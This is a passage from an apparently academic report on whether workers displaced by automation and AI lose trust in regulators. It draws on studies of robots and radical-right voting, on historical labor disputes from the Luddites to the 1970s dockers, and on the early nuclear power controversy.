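In the working paper, people whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party when exposure was measured with the Oxford scores, and 1.3 points more likely when it was measured with the survey scores. The invented man and woman differ in exposure by slightly more than one standard deviation, so by the Oxford estimate he would be about 3 points more likely than her to vote that way.

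Bocconi University gives similar figures for real places in its summary of the 2021 version. In Lombardy in 2006, the researchers expected the most and least exposed people to differ by more than 3 points. In the North region of France in 2002, where exposure was far more unequal, the gap was as much as 6.5 points. Average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5 percent, so even a 3-point gap is large. But far-right parties won more than 20 percent of the vote in the 2024 European Parliament election, according to Equitable Growth, and a gap of this size could explain only part of the rise.

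Exposure to robots increased support for right-wing parties that oppose free trade and European integration. It reduced support for mainstream parties on both the left and the right, and protectionist parties of the left made no measurable gains. This is puzzling because other researchers have found that workers in automatable jobs want the government to do more about inequality. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of redistribution, and that weaker unions no longer tied factory workers to the left. They were later collecting data on union membership by industry and region to test the union explanation, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*.

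### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped to elect Donald Trump. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets and used the industries people worked in to estimate how much robot use had grown in each between 2011 and 2015. They compared that growth with the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

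Before any adjustments, a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure moved toward Trump by 1.3 points more than a county at the 25th. The link was smaller but remained after adjustment for education, race, unemployment, manufacturing and Chinese imports, and in comparisons of counties within the same state. The paper's best estimate, which relied on where industries were located in 1980, was a gain for Trump of 1.3 points for each extra robot per thousand workers. The paper also used robot adoption in Europe as an instrument, but in the most demanding version of that test it barely predicted American adoption, so that result is of little use.

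They then calculated how the election might have gone if the use of robots had grown more slowly.

| Robot growth | Trump's electoral votes | Clinton's electoral votes | Winner in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 306 | 232 | Trump by 0.72 points |
| 10% lower | 290 | 248 | Trump by 0.64 points |
| 75% lower | 280 | 258 | Trump by 0.15 points |
| 95% lower | 260 | 278 | Clinton by 0.01 points |

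Hillary Clinton becomes president only in the last row, where she wins Pennsylvania by one vote in ten thousand. If the true effect of robots were even slightly smaller than the estimate, Trump would still have won. Frey and colleagues advise caution about the exercise. The county results are more reliable, and they suggest that robots moved some votes toward Trump, but they don't establish who would have won otherwise.

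The Democrats held the White House in 2016, so a vote for Trump was also an ordinary vote against the party in power. The European results are harder to explain that way, since mainstream parties lost support on both sides.

### Less satisfied with government and democracy

Anelli and colleagues found that people with more exposure to robots were less satisfied with their national government and with the way democracy worked in their country. These people also felt less able to influence politics, were less likely to have a permanent contract, and were more likely to expect unemployment within a year. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they did not test whether the dissatisfied people were the same ones who turned to the radical right.

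In David Easton's terms, unhappiness with the national government is a loss of specific support. Unhappiness with the way democracy works comes closer to a loss of diffuse support, although it may partly arise because more exposed people have a gloomier view of the economy.

These results help address a weakness of surveys of job fears, which can't rule out that distrust causes the fear. Distrust of politicians can't change a person's age or the number of robots in Sweden, so it can't have caused their exposure to robots. This is evidence against the view that distrust always comes first. Education is still a difficulty, because people with less schooling may be less satisfied with government even without automation.

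The findings fit the early steps of the spillover account, in which dissatisfaction over lost work spreads to the government and then to democracy, but they don't cover individual agencies. The European Social Survey, the source of the data, also asks people how much they trust the police and the legal system, neither of which had anything to do with robots. If people exposed to robots also trusted the police less, that would be good evidence of spillover.

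Averages can hide these effects. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, note that signs of political dissatisfaction appear when researchers compare individuals but not when they compare whole regions. Robots benefit some people in a region, such as managers and skilled technicians, and hurt others. National polls on AI may hide similar differences, since average confidence in regulators could hold steady while call-center workers lose confidence and software engineers gain it.

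### People who fear falling

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, followed the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the UK over time, focusing on routine workers such as clerks and machine operators. Between 25 and 30 percent of workers in rich democracies hold routine jobs. The number of these jobs has fallen a great deal, but most of the decline comes from employers hiring fewer replacements when people leave, so many routine workers keep their jobs until they retire.

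Kurer found that support for right-wing populist parties came from a sense of losing social status, not from unemployment or material hardship. People who kept jobs in shrinking occupations worried about their status and liked nostalgic, socially conservative messages, while those who lost their jobs responded with economic demands. In an early version of the study, Kurer reported that support for these parties dropped as soon as voters left routine work, whether they ended up better or worse off.

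Survey data from 11 western European countries show a similar pattern. Among people who said they were coping on their income, those in more automatable jobs were more likely to vote for the radical right. There was no such increase among people who found it difficult to live on their income. Those in the most difficulty were less likely to vote for the main left-wing parties as their risk of automation rose, and they were the most likely not to vote. These figures are based on people's current occupation, so they miss the risk someone faced in an earlier job, such as a car worker who became a janitor.

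Ciccolini, in *Who Is Left Behind?*, used data from 23 elections to distinguish becoming poorer from falling behind other people. The populist radical right did better among social classes that were losing ground relative to others. A class can lose ground this way while its members' incomes stay the same.

The months when the call-center worker hears that a chatbot is coming could therefore matter more politically than the months after it arrives. Perceived displacement may do political damage even where measured displacement stays low. Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy might be ineffective against right-wing populism, and a better unemployment benefit would do little for someone who still has a job and feels looked down on.

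### Blaming trade and immigrants

Radical-right parties campaign against immigration and, in Europe, against the EU, although neither immigrants nor the EU installed the robots. In a large American election survey from 2016, workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and want less immigration, even after adjusting for the usual explanations of such views. In an experiment by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, cited by Anelli and colleagues, people who had to propose layoffs chose more immigrants to lay off when the reason was labor-saving automation than when it was a general restructuring.

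One explanation is that workers misidentify the cause. If so, telling them about automation should change their minds. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarizes three experiments in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this. The information neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. People kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs, according to *Automation, immigration and fear* (Axios, 2019).

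In a 2014 poll that Frey and colleagues cite, 35 percent of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54 said technology replacing jobs was one reason they weren't working, and 32 percent named jobs going overseas.

*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023) offers a better explanation. Americans like technology, even though they worry about losing jobs to it. In a survey experiment, people faced with a technological threat turned to policies against outsiders that they thought would improve wages and job prospects at home. A worker who reasons this way knows that a machine took his job but still wants fewer immigrants competing for the jobs that are left. That remedy may be mistaken as economics even though he is right about the cause.

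People also care about the cause of a job loss for its own sake. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) observe that a stronger safety net would help manufacturing workers whether automation or offshoring threatened their jobs. Yet voters and policymakers care intensely about which one was responsible, and politicians who favor a stronger safety net also tend to want less globalization.

### Whether the makers of AI will get the blame

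Few people in Lombardy in 2006 could have named a company that made industrial robots. These companies sold only to other firms, and politicians rarely attacked them. People angry about automation now have an obvious target, because AI companies and their chief executives are famous and most Americans in the CBS poll thought the companies were trying to replace human workers.

Immigrants may still get some of the blame, since the Substituters, who expected AI to replace workers' skills, leaned toward both taxing AI and cutting immigration. People can blame two targets at once, or punish a different target from the one they blame.

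Nationality could also affect whom workers blame. The best-known AI companies are American, so a German worker's resentment of them can draw on the same economic nationalism that once turned voters against imports. The European Commission might gain trust if people see its fines as protection from foreign firms. For American workers, these companies are domestic, and the US government has at times worked closely with them, which makes it easier to blame the officials who oversee AI too.

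If people blame an AI company, they would first lose trust in that company's safety policy. Whether they also lose trust in a public testing body probably depends on whose side they think it is on. An institute that tests models with the companies' permission could look like their partner, even if its findings embarrass them.

### From industrial robots to generative AI

Robots mainly hurt factory workers without much education, and generative AI threatens different people. Under the Oxford scores that Anelli and colleagues used, a job counts as harder to automate if it needs original intellectual work, artistic skill, or the ability to persuade and care for others. Illustrators would have looked fairly safe, and so would workers whose main skill was calming angry customers. Because the scores predate generative AI, a researcher using them now would place some of the most worried people in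 the safe group.

Graduates used to benefit from technological change, but *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (2025), a study of party preferences, reports that highly educated people are now almost as concerned about losing their jobs as others are. They may respond differently from factory workers, since they tend to know more about politics and are less drawn to the radical right. For example, a translator who loses clients to AI might campaign for copyright reform rather than vote for a nationalist party.

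Office software is a closer precedent for AI than welding robots are, and it seems not to have changed how people voted. When Anelli and colleagues added investment in information technology to their analysis, they found that it had no significant effect on votes, while the effect of robots remained. Frey and colleagues note that their robot data leave out software. But the software of those years mostly helped educated office workers do their jobs, whereas generative AI can do some of those jobs itself.

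*The Robots are Coming for Our Jobs* (Prieto and Titelman, 2024) addresses AI more directly. It uses a 2020 survey of more than 20,000 people in 18 Latin American countries, which asked whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created and whether robots would take the respondent's own job within ten years. People who held either fear were more likely to say they wouldn't mind an undemocratic government if it solved the country's problems. The fears were thus linked to lower legitimacy for democracy itself, and worry about money did not fully explain the link. But the survey measured fears at a single moment, so it can't show whether the fears or the views on democracy came first.

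The European studies could not measure trust in AI regulators, because the elections they covered ended in 2015 and the UK institute opened in 2023. Factory robots did have overseers of a kind, the safety inspectors who check that machines don't injure the people working beside them. Like an AI testing agency, these inspectors dealt with physical danger and had no say over who kept a job. The closest test of the question using robots would be a study of whether workers in heavily automated regions came to distrust the inspectors.

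## Labor movements against machines, from the Luddites to the 1970s

The studies of industrial robots show that exposed workers thought less of their government, but they don't show what those workers had asked it to do. Older disputes over machinery left better records of what workers asked for. Workers petitioned Parliament, complained to regulators or bargained through a union, and their letters, votes and lawsuits give some idea of whether they kept trusting the people they had turned to.

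None of these disputes involved an agency that tested machines for danger. The nearest equivalents to today's AI oversight bodies were a parliament that could have banned certain goods, a wartime labor board, and the trustee of a fund for musicians.

### The Luddites and Parliament

In early 1811, stocking makers in the villages around Nottingham began disabling and smashing knitting machines. Over the next year or so, similar attacks spread to the wool finishers of Yorkshire and the cotton weavers of Lancashire, and many attackers signed their threats with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, far more than Wellington took to fight the French in Spain and Portugal in 1808, as Hobsbawm (1952) pointed out in *The machine breakers*.

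The historian E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that Luddism broke out because Parliament was abandoning old laws that had protected skilled trades. Macmillan's textbook *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* makes much the same case. Parliament had repealed rules on wages, apprenticeship and machinery despite repeated appeals from workers, and in 1799 it banned trade unions. If this is right, workers trusted Parliament to regulate machines and began breaking them only when it failed to do so.

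The argument fits Yorkshire best. The croppers there trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand, and for years they had relied on old laws to keep out a finishing machine called the gig mill. Parliament held inquiries in 1803 and 1806 and repealed the laws in 1809, as Randall (2006) describes in *'Engines of Mischief'*. Mill owners then began to install shearing frames, which could do the croppers' job. In February 1812, bands of men with blackened faces started smashing the frames. That April they failed to storm a large mill at Rawfolds, and two weeks later gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

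Still, the croppers waited almost three years after the repeal to attack. In that time, Britain's economic war with Napoleon led the United States to close its ports to British ships, which ruined the market for Yorkshire cloth, and two bad harvests pushed up the price of food. According to Murray State University's pages on the Luddites, lost markets and hunger threatened textile workers more than machines did. The repeal left the croppers without a legal remedy, but the slump probably explains why they attacked when they did.

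Nottinghamshire's stocking makers, known as framework knitters, mostly rented their machines from merchants called hosiers. They objected to falling pay and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings that hosiers had made by cutting pieces out of wide cloth and sewing them together. Knitters had long used the wide frames that produced this cloth to make other goods without complaint. In March 1811 a crowd marched into Nottingham to put its case to the hosiers, and on the same day others broke about 50 frames in the village of Arnold. The hosiers promised to restore the old prices. The promise held over the summer but then broke down, and the attacks resumed.

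The knitters first turned to their employers. By the end of 1811 they were also asking the hosiers for advice on an address to Parliament, but petitioning became their main effort only in 1812, after months of frame-breaking had failed to produce a lasting agreement. The violence began before they had put a bill to Parliament, so the bill's rejection could not have started it.

A defender of Thompson could reply that regulation had already failed the knitters because nobody was enforcing it. The knitters believed that the charter King Charles II had granted their trade banned cut-ups. In a declaration of January 1, 1812, reprinted in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, they claimed that the charter empowered them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. They wanted the trade regulated, and they saw breaking these frames as enforcing the law.

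Hobsbawm's explanation does not depend on a loss of faith. He called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a technique that British workers had used since the 17th century. Workers who were scattered across villages and had no strike fund could not easily stop production by staying at home, but breaking a machine was certain to stop it and kept strikebreakers out. Miners in Northumberland burned pit machinery in the 1740s and won a large pay rise. Hobsbawm's explanation fits Nottinghamshire well, since the knitters spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates, but it fits Yorkshire less well, because the croppers wanted the machines gone. Randall treats the disputes in the three regions as separate, each with its own history, and the evidence supports him. In Lancashire, attacks on power looms took place alongside food riots and political protest, so no single cause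 explains the unrest there.

In February 1812, Parliament responded with a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death. The existing penalty of up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony had never worked, and one supporter of the bill said that peace "would be cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". Some members of the House of Lords formally protested that the bill would disgrace both houses, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. George Coldham, the Nottingham town clerk, was worried because his informers had told him they would stop helping if their evidence could get a man hanged.

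The knitters kept petitioning the Parliament that had just threatened to hang them. A committee led by Gravenor Henson collected signatures around the county and lobbied in London for a bill to regulate the trade. Henson was hopeful, writing that they had only "Dr Smith's Disciples to contend with", meaning followers of the economist Adam Smith. Their persistence suggests that one harsh act by an institution does not always destroy people's faith in it.

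The House of Lords rejected the Framework-knitters Bill in a single afternoon on July 24, 1812. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate, in which all four speakers opposed the bill. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that a minimum wage would lead employers to dismiss workers whenever trade was slack, and that banning cut-ups was like banning worsted stockings in the belief that everyone would then wear silk. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, said trade did best when legislators left it alone. The home secretary, Lord Sidmouth, hoped nobody would ever introduce such a bill again.

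Few knitters recorded what they thought of Parliament after that. By 1814 the knitters were striking against individual firms. Randall suggests that in Yorkshire, frustration may have drawn more croppers toward radicals who wanted to change how the country elected Parliament. People who wanted this reform had lost trust in Parliament's members but still thought it mattered who sat there.

The silence of the Luddites' neighbors is the clearest sign of what people thought of the authorities. Nottingham's leaders offered £2,000 in rewards and got almost nothing in return, and Hobsbawm writes that nobody in the county denounced a single Luddite. Some of this silence surely came from sympathy, as the town clerk complained, though some may have come from fear, because a notice in Ned Ludd's name threatened informers with death.

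### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began the largest wave of unrest in English history. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, many of them in the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Rioters burned barns and attacked officials, and in the second half of 1830 alone they attacked 514 threshing machines. The machines separated grain from its husks, a job that had supplied up to half of laborers' winter income when they did it by hand.

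Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, along with a bad harvest, low poor relief and the loss of common land. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much the machines mattered. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, and added machines listed in government farming surveys. They matched the machines to riots in 9,674 parishes, the smallest units of local government. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with at least one.

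This gap could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. So the two economists used soil type as an instrumental variable, the same method as in the studies of industrial robots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on England's heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil should therefore have had more machines, for reasons unrelated to the mood of their laborers.

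The calculation has two steps. Moving from a parish with no heavy soil to one with nothing else lowers the number of recorded machines by 0.034 on average, and lowers the number of riots by 0.218. If soil affects riots only through machines, then

riots per machine = 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

Caprettini and Voth estimate that each machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots between 1830 and 1832, depending on the version. A simple comparison that adjusts for other differences between parishes gives fewer than 0.4.

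The larger figure is hard to take literally because the average parish had only 0.31 riots. A likely reason the figure is so high is that the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those (11 percent) had appeared in an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and the effect of each real machine falls to roughly 0.7 riots, which is still large.

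The soil method holds up fairly well. Heavy soil was not linked to poor relief, population density, the share of farm workers, or unrest before 1830. But earlier unrest was so rare, at 0.07 recorded incidents per parish over seven decades, that the check on it could have detected only large differences. Wheat districts might also have had other reasons for anger in 1830, such as a worse harvest.

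Machines led to fewer riots where laborers could look for work elsewhere. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive because the soil method works poorly on half the data and they had to use the simple comparison instead.

Many local magistrates, the authorities closest to the laborers, gave way. Hobsbawm found that magistrates had "in many instances" recommended that farmers stop using the machines. In one part of Wiltshire, farmers put their own machines out in the open for the crowd to destroy. The home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked the magistrates and reminded them that the law protected machines like any other property. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the government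 carried out only a small number.

A laborer in 1830 could thus have come to think better of his magistrate and much worse of the government in London. Caprettini and Voth can't say whether he did, because they counted all kinds of riots together, and a riot is little evidence of whom the rioters trusted. The riots may also have had an effect similar to a restriction on machinery, even though no regulator had imposed one. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, they reported that the adoption of new machines slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted.

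### Musicians and "canned music"

The loss of theater work among American musicians in the 1920s is the closest precedent for AI displacing creative workers. Theaters hired musicians to accompany silent films, and by 1926 about 22,000 people played in theater pits. That year Warner Brothers showed New York audiences a film with recorded sound. An orchestra of 15 cost a theater about $46,800 a year, while a sound system for a large house cost at most $15,000 to install. By 1930 fewer than 14,000 musicians still had theater jobs, and the number soon settled at around 5,000, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953).

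Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, appealed first to the public. Its president, Joseph Weber, thought that nobody could block a new technology for long but that audiences might reject this one. From 1929 the union bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines to attack "canned music" as a threat to art, and it avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines. More than three million people sent in coupons to join its Music Defense League. Audiences said they preferred live music but kept buying tickets to sound films. The campaign cost nearly a million dollars and, at best, slowed the losses a little.

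The musicians also turned to regulators and courts, with little more success. In 1930 they complained to the Federal Radio Commission that stations were passing off records as live performances. The commission's rules required stations to announce records but did not limit their use. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that musicians could stop radio stations from playing their records without permission, but in 1940 a federal appeals court held that their rights ended when the record was sold. Meanwhile, the union had won a promise from the radio networks and their affiliates to spend an extra $2 million on staff musicians, but the Department of Justice advised that the deal was illegal, and it lapsed in 1940.

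James Petrillo became the union's president that year. He had long argued that musicians were unlike other workers who lost jobs to machines, because they were making the recordings that replaced them. Illustrators make a similar complaint when a company trains an image generator on their pictures. But record companies needed musicians in the studio for each new song, so musicians could refuse to record. Screenwriters and actors had similar leverage when they struck in 2023, while illustrators cannot withhold pictures that are already online.

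On August 1, 1942, Petrillo stopped all union musicians from recording. Leiter reports a Gallup poll in which 73 percent of Americans wanted the government to take legal action against him. The Department of Justice sued and lost. The National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, ordered the musicians back to work in June 1944 and told both sides to negotiate over a fund for musicians. The union replied that the board had no authority over it. President Franklin Roosevelt asked Petrillo by telegram to comply, and Petrillo refused.

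The union's refusal to record worked. Decca Records settled in September 1943, and its rivals Columbia and RCA Victor followed in November 1944 because Decca was recording nearly all the new songs and starting to attract their artists. The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents on most records sold. The money went into a fund that the union ran itself and spent on free concerts in schools, hospitals and parks. The fund collected about $4.5 million between 1943 and 1947, according to its successor, the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022). That paid for nearly 19,000 performances and more than 450,000 single engagements, or about $10 per engagement.

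Petrillo fought the government for years over lost jobs, but he did not treat all of its institutions alike. When he barred school orchestras from network radio, Congress responded with the Lea Act of 1946, which restricted what the union could demand from broadcasters. Petrillo deliberately broke the law to test it. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in June 1947, he said, "The Supreme Court has spoken, and I bow to its dictates." He had rejected the labor board's right to decide but accepted the court's, even though both had ruled against him. The threat of prison may have influenced him, and a lower court acquitted him the next year.

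Also in 1947, the Taft-Hartley Act, which limited union power, made it illegal for employers to pay into a fund that a union controlled alone. Petrillo was reluctant to give the companies a say. He imposed another recording ban on January 1, 1948, which lasted until December. The ban ended with the creation of the Music Performance Trust Fund under an independent trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum. The companies appointed Rosenbaum, and the secretary of labor was to choose any successor. The government's lawyers approved the arrangement because the trustee did not represent the union. Rosenbaum ran the new fund much as the union had run the old one, and the union thought well of him.

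The musicians who made the records liked the arrangement less, because neither fund paid them royalties and the concert money went largely to members in small towns, many of whom earned their living outside music. Berliner (2016), a member of the New York local, describes their revolt in *Another Take on James Petrillo*. Many musicians in the big cities believed that Petrillo used the original fund to buy votes at union conventions. By the mid-1950s the trust fund was spreading about $2 million a year over 179,000 people, or $11.60 each. Recording musicians in Los Angeles sued the union for $15 million and founded a rival, the Musicians Guild of America, which won the right to represent television musicians in 1958. The Guild's members rejoined the old union in 1961 on terms that gave half of the trust fund's money to the people who played on the records.

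Berliner calls Petrillo the recording musicians' enemy, but he was replying to a union lawyer who had presented Petrillo as a hero, so his account gives one side of the dispute. Still, the 1961 terms confirm that the dispute was about where the money went. An independent trustee made the fund legal and harder for a union boss to abuse, but did nothing for musicians who objected to how the money was distributed. A fund for artists who lose work to AI would also have to choose between paying those whose pictures trained the software and paying those who lost commissions. Many illustrators would belong to both groups, but not all.

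### The dockers' bargain

Dockworkers on the US West Coast made their bargain before the machines arrived. After a 1934 strike, their union, later called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won hiring halls that gave jobs first to the men who had worked least. It had also built up rules on how many men a job needed and how often they had to handle the same cargo. Shipping companies wanted these rules gone. The union's president, Harry Bridges, expected to lose them eventually and preferred to sell them while employers would still pay well for them.

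In October 1960 the union and the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, whose text appears in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960). The union gave up its restrictions on repeated handling and on the size of loads and work gangs. Subject to safety rules, employers could change working methods and were "freed of restrictions on the introduction of labor-saving devices", as quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. In return, the existing workforce got guaranteed employment and large improvements in pay and benefits, according to Labor Arts.

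The members voted on the agreement, which gives a rare direct measure of support for a deal over machines. They ratified it by two to one, according to Workers' Liberty, a British socialist group. In 1966 a second agreement raised the lump sum for a retiring docker to around $13,000, but it passed by only seven to five, a fall in support from about 67 percent to 58 percent. The second deal dropped a guarantee of 35 hours' work a week, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history of San Francisco. It also let employers hire "steady men", who worked permanently for one company and did not have to go back to the hiring hall.

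FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* presents the use of steady men to run the new container cranes as an attack on the hiring hall, which had kept dockers' earnings roughly equal. Containers also threatened dockers' work. Other workers could pack them miles inland, so part of the job left the docks, which few people had foreseen in 1960.

The Pacific Maritime Association's chronology (2025) shows the conflict building in the months before the contract expired. On April 8, 1971, dockers around San Francisco Bay refused to handle containers that other workers had packed. In June the employers accused members of the San Francisco local of defying an arbitrator's order not to interfere with the steady men during negotiations. The coast-wide strike that followed lasted 134 days, interrupted by a court order the government obtained under the Taft-Hartley Act. Workers' Liberty describes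 the strike as the first organized opposition to the leadership in the union's history, but the group is hostile to union officials in general and would be inclined to see it that way.

Travis Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, writes that the fear of mechanization was sharpest among younger dockers, who felt they had never received their "share of the machine". The older men had received the bonuses and guarantees, while the younger ones inherited a job with fewer rules to protect it. The strike did little to settle who controlled the pace of mechanization. Most of the distrust seems to have been directed at the union leaders who had made the bargain, and to have come from people who had gained little from it. The graduates whom firms now fail to hire are in an even weaker position, because they have no vote on agreements between an employer and its staff.

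### Scandinavian agreements on computers

In Norway and Sweden, unions asked for a say over new technology before it had done much damage. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the country's largest, began by trying to understand computers for itself. Unlike employers, who had engineers, workers had nobody to tell them what a new planning system would do to the shop floor, so a right to be consulted would have been worth little to them. *The Trade Unions* by Kristen Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975) describes the union's study as the first major research project in Norway that a union had run without employers. Nygaard was a computer scientist who had helped invent the programming language Simula.

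In 1975 Norway's main union and employer federations signed a national data agreement on computer systems. It required companies to inform workers' representatives about planned systems early enough for their views to count, and in language that a person without technical training could follow. Workers could also choose one of their representatives to specialize in the subject. In 1977 a Norwegian law on working conditions gave workers a right to training in the systems that managers used to plan and control work.

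Sweden's reform grew partly out of anger at the unions. Strikes spread across the country in 1969, and union leaders, who had concentrated on wages, were surprised when their members demanded a say in how companies ran the workplace. The Co-determination Act of 1976 required employers to negotiate with the union before any major change, including a change in technology. If the talks failed, the employer could still go ahead.

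These laws offer workers something close to what procedural justice theory recommends, a real chance to speak before a decision. Four decades later, the Norwegian research institute Fafo still described the country's labor relations as close cooperation, with strong participation by workers inside companies. The data agreements may not be the cause, because Norwegians also trusted their institutions before 1975 and jobs were plentiful in the 1970s. Since workers had a voice and also expected to keep their jobs, the Norwegian case doesn't show which mattered more to them.

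The model also depends on having an employer. The call-center worker could elect someone to question his company about the chatbot, at least if his workplace has a union, but the illustrator works for dozens of clients and has no one to negotiate with. And a Norwegian metalworker's trust in his shop steward might not lead him to trust a government regulator, just as Danes' high trust in their public institutions has not made them trust AI.

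### Comparing the cases

| Workers | Whom they turned to first | What happened | Their faith afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire knitters, 1811–12 | Employers, then Parliament | Employers' promises broke down; Parliament voted for the death penalty and rejected the knitters' bill | Petitioned Parliament even after the death penalty; later relied on strikes |
| Yorkshire croppers, 1803–12 | Parliament, to keep the old laws | Repeal in 1809 | Turned to violence; some perhaps to radical politics |
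| English farm laborers, 1830 | Local magistrates and farmers | Many magistrates gave way; the government sent troops | Unknown |
| American musicians, 1929–61 | The public, then regulators and courts | Little help; the union won a fund by striking | Defied the labor board but accepted the Supreme Court; recording musicians turned against their union |
| West Coast dockers, 1960–72 | Their own union | Gave up work rules for money and job guarantees | Support for the deal fell from 67 to 58 percent, then a long strike |
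| Norwegian and Swedish workers, 1970s | Their unions, then the law | Rights to information and negotiation | Cooperation stayed strong, but it had been strong before |

These cases give little support to the idea of spillover. The knitters petitioned a Parliament that had voted to hang frame-breakers, and Petrillo obeyed one federal institution after defying another. People who felt they had not received their share most distrusted whoever had promised them protection or distributed the compensation. For the musicians and the dockers, that was their own union. By this reasoning, a testing agency that has never promised anyone a job should face less distrust than a politician who has.

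### Quiet losses

Historians did not pick these cases at random. People remember the Luddites because they smashed machines and the dockers because they won good terms. Far more often, workers complained about a new machine and then left, and no committee, trial or book followed. Hobsbawm thought that resistance to machines had been "surprisingly weak in practice", noting that printers accepted the power press after 1815 with little trouble. Caprettini and Voth remark that unrest over technology has so far been rare.

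Their study is the only one here that avoids the problem, because it includes the parishes that had no riots. These made up 86 percent of all parishes and nearly three-quarters of those with a recorded threshing machine. Laborers in the parishes without riots may have trusted their magistrates, or they may have resented them but avoided trouble.

The surviving documents are also selective. Much of what historians know about the Luddites comes from letters to the Home Office by magistrates and spies, who had reasons to see a conspiracy against the state. Accounts of the dockers' dispute come largely from the employers, the union and the union's left-wing critics, all of whom had a stake in it.

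Bargains that survive also tend to make compensation look better than it was, because the workers who got nothing had often left by then. The musicians' union had 146,326 members in 1929 and 101,111 in 1934. The Depression and recorded sound each account for part of the fall. The 45,000 who were no longer members had no vote when the union won its fund ten years later, and nobody seems to have asked their opinion of the fund or of the government that had let theaters drop their live musicians.

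## Public backlash against nuclear power and genetically modified food

Unlike the machine-breakers, musicians and dockworkers, opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food had safety agencies to distrust. Neither dispute was mainly about jobs, but in both, people came to distrust a technology along with the officials who oversaw it. The records are good enough to show roughly where the distrust started.

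### The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress also told it to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and to protect the public from the plants' dangers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the safety work, and an official NRC history calls the three roles in many respects "inseparable and incompatible".

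Few people objected to nuclear power at first. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a permit in 1956 and had an operating license by 1960 "without a murmur of protest", according to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission history. Protests grew in the late 1960s, and the Atomic Energy Commission's responses often made them worse.

One dispute was about emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system should flood the core before the fuel melts. In Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, engineers heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape and then injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

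A real core was 12 feet long, and the model differed from a real reactor in other ways too, so the test did not show that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities were pressing the AEC for faster licenses, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to back a new type of reactor. When the result became public, critics could plausibly say that the AEC cared more about building reactors than about safety.

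In another dispute, the AEC was in a similar position to an AI testing agency that has no say over jobs. Nuclear plants discharged warm water into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. The AEC refused to regulate this because the law gave it authority only over radiation, and federal courts agreed. Critics still accused it of ignoring a serious problem. A call-center worker might react the same way if an AI agency told him, correctly, that his job was outside its authority. But the AEC had also opposed bills that would have given it authority over warm water unless they set the same conditions for coal and oil plants, so people had some reason to think it did not want the power.

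The AEC did not win back its critics when it proposed in 1971 to cut the radiation that plants could release by a factor of about 100. Many doubted that it would enforce the new limits. The Vietnam War had also lowered trust in government generally. After hearing Victor Bond, a radiation expert at a government laboratory, debate a critic of the AEC, one student said that Bond "sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government." Distrust caused by the war had spilled over to Bond, who had nothing to do with it.

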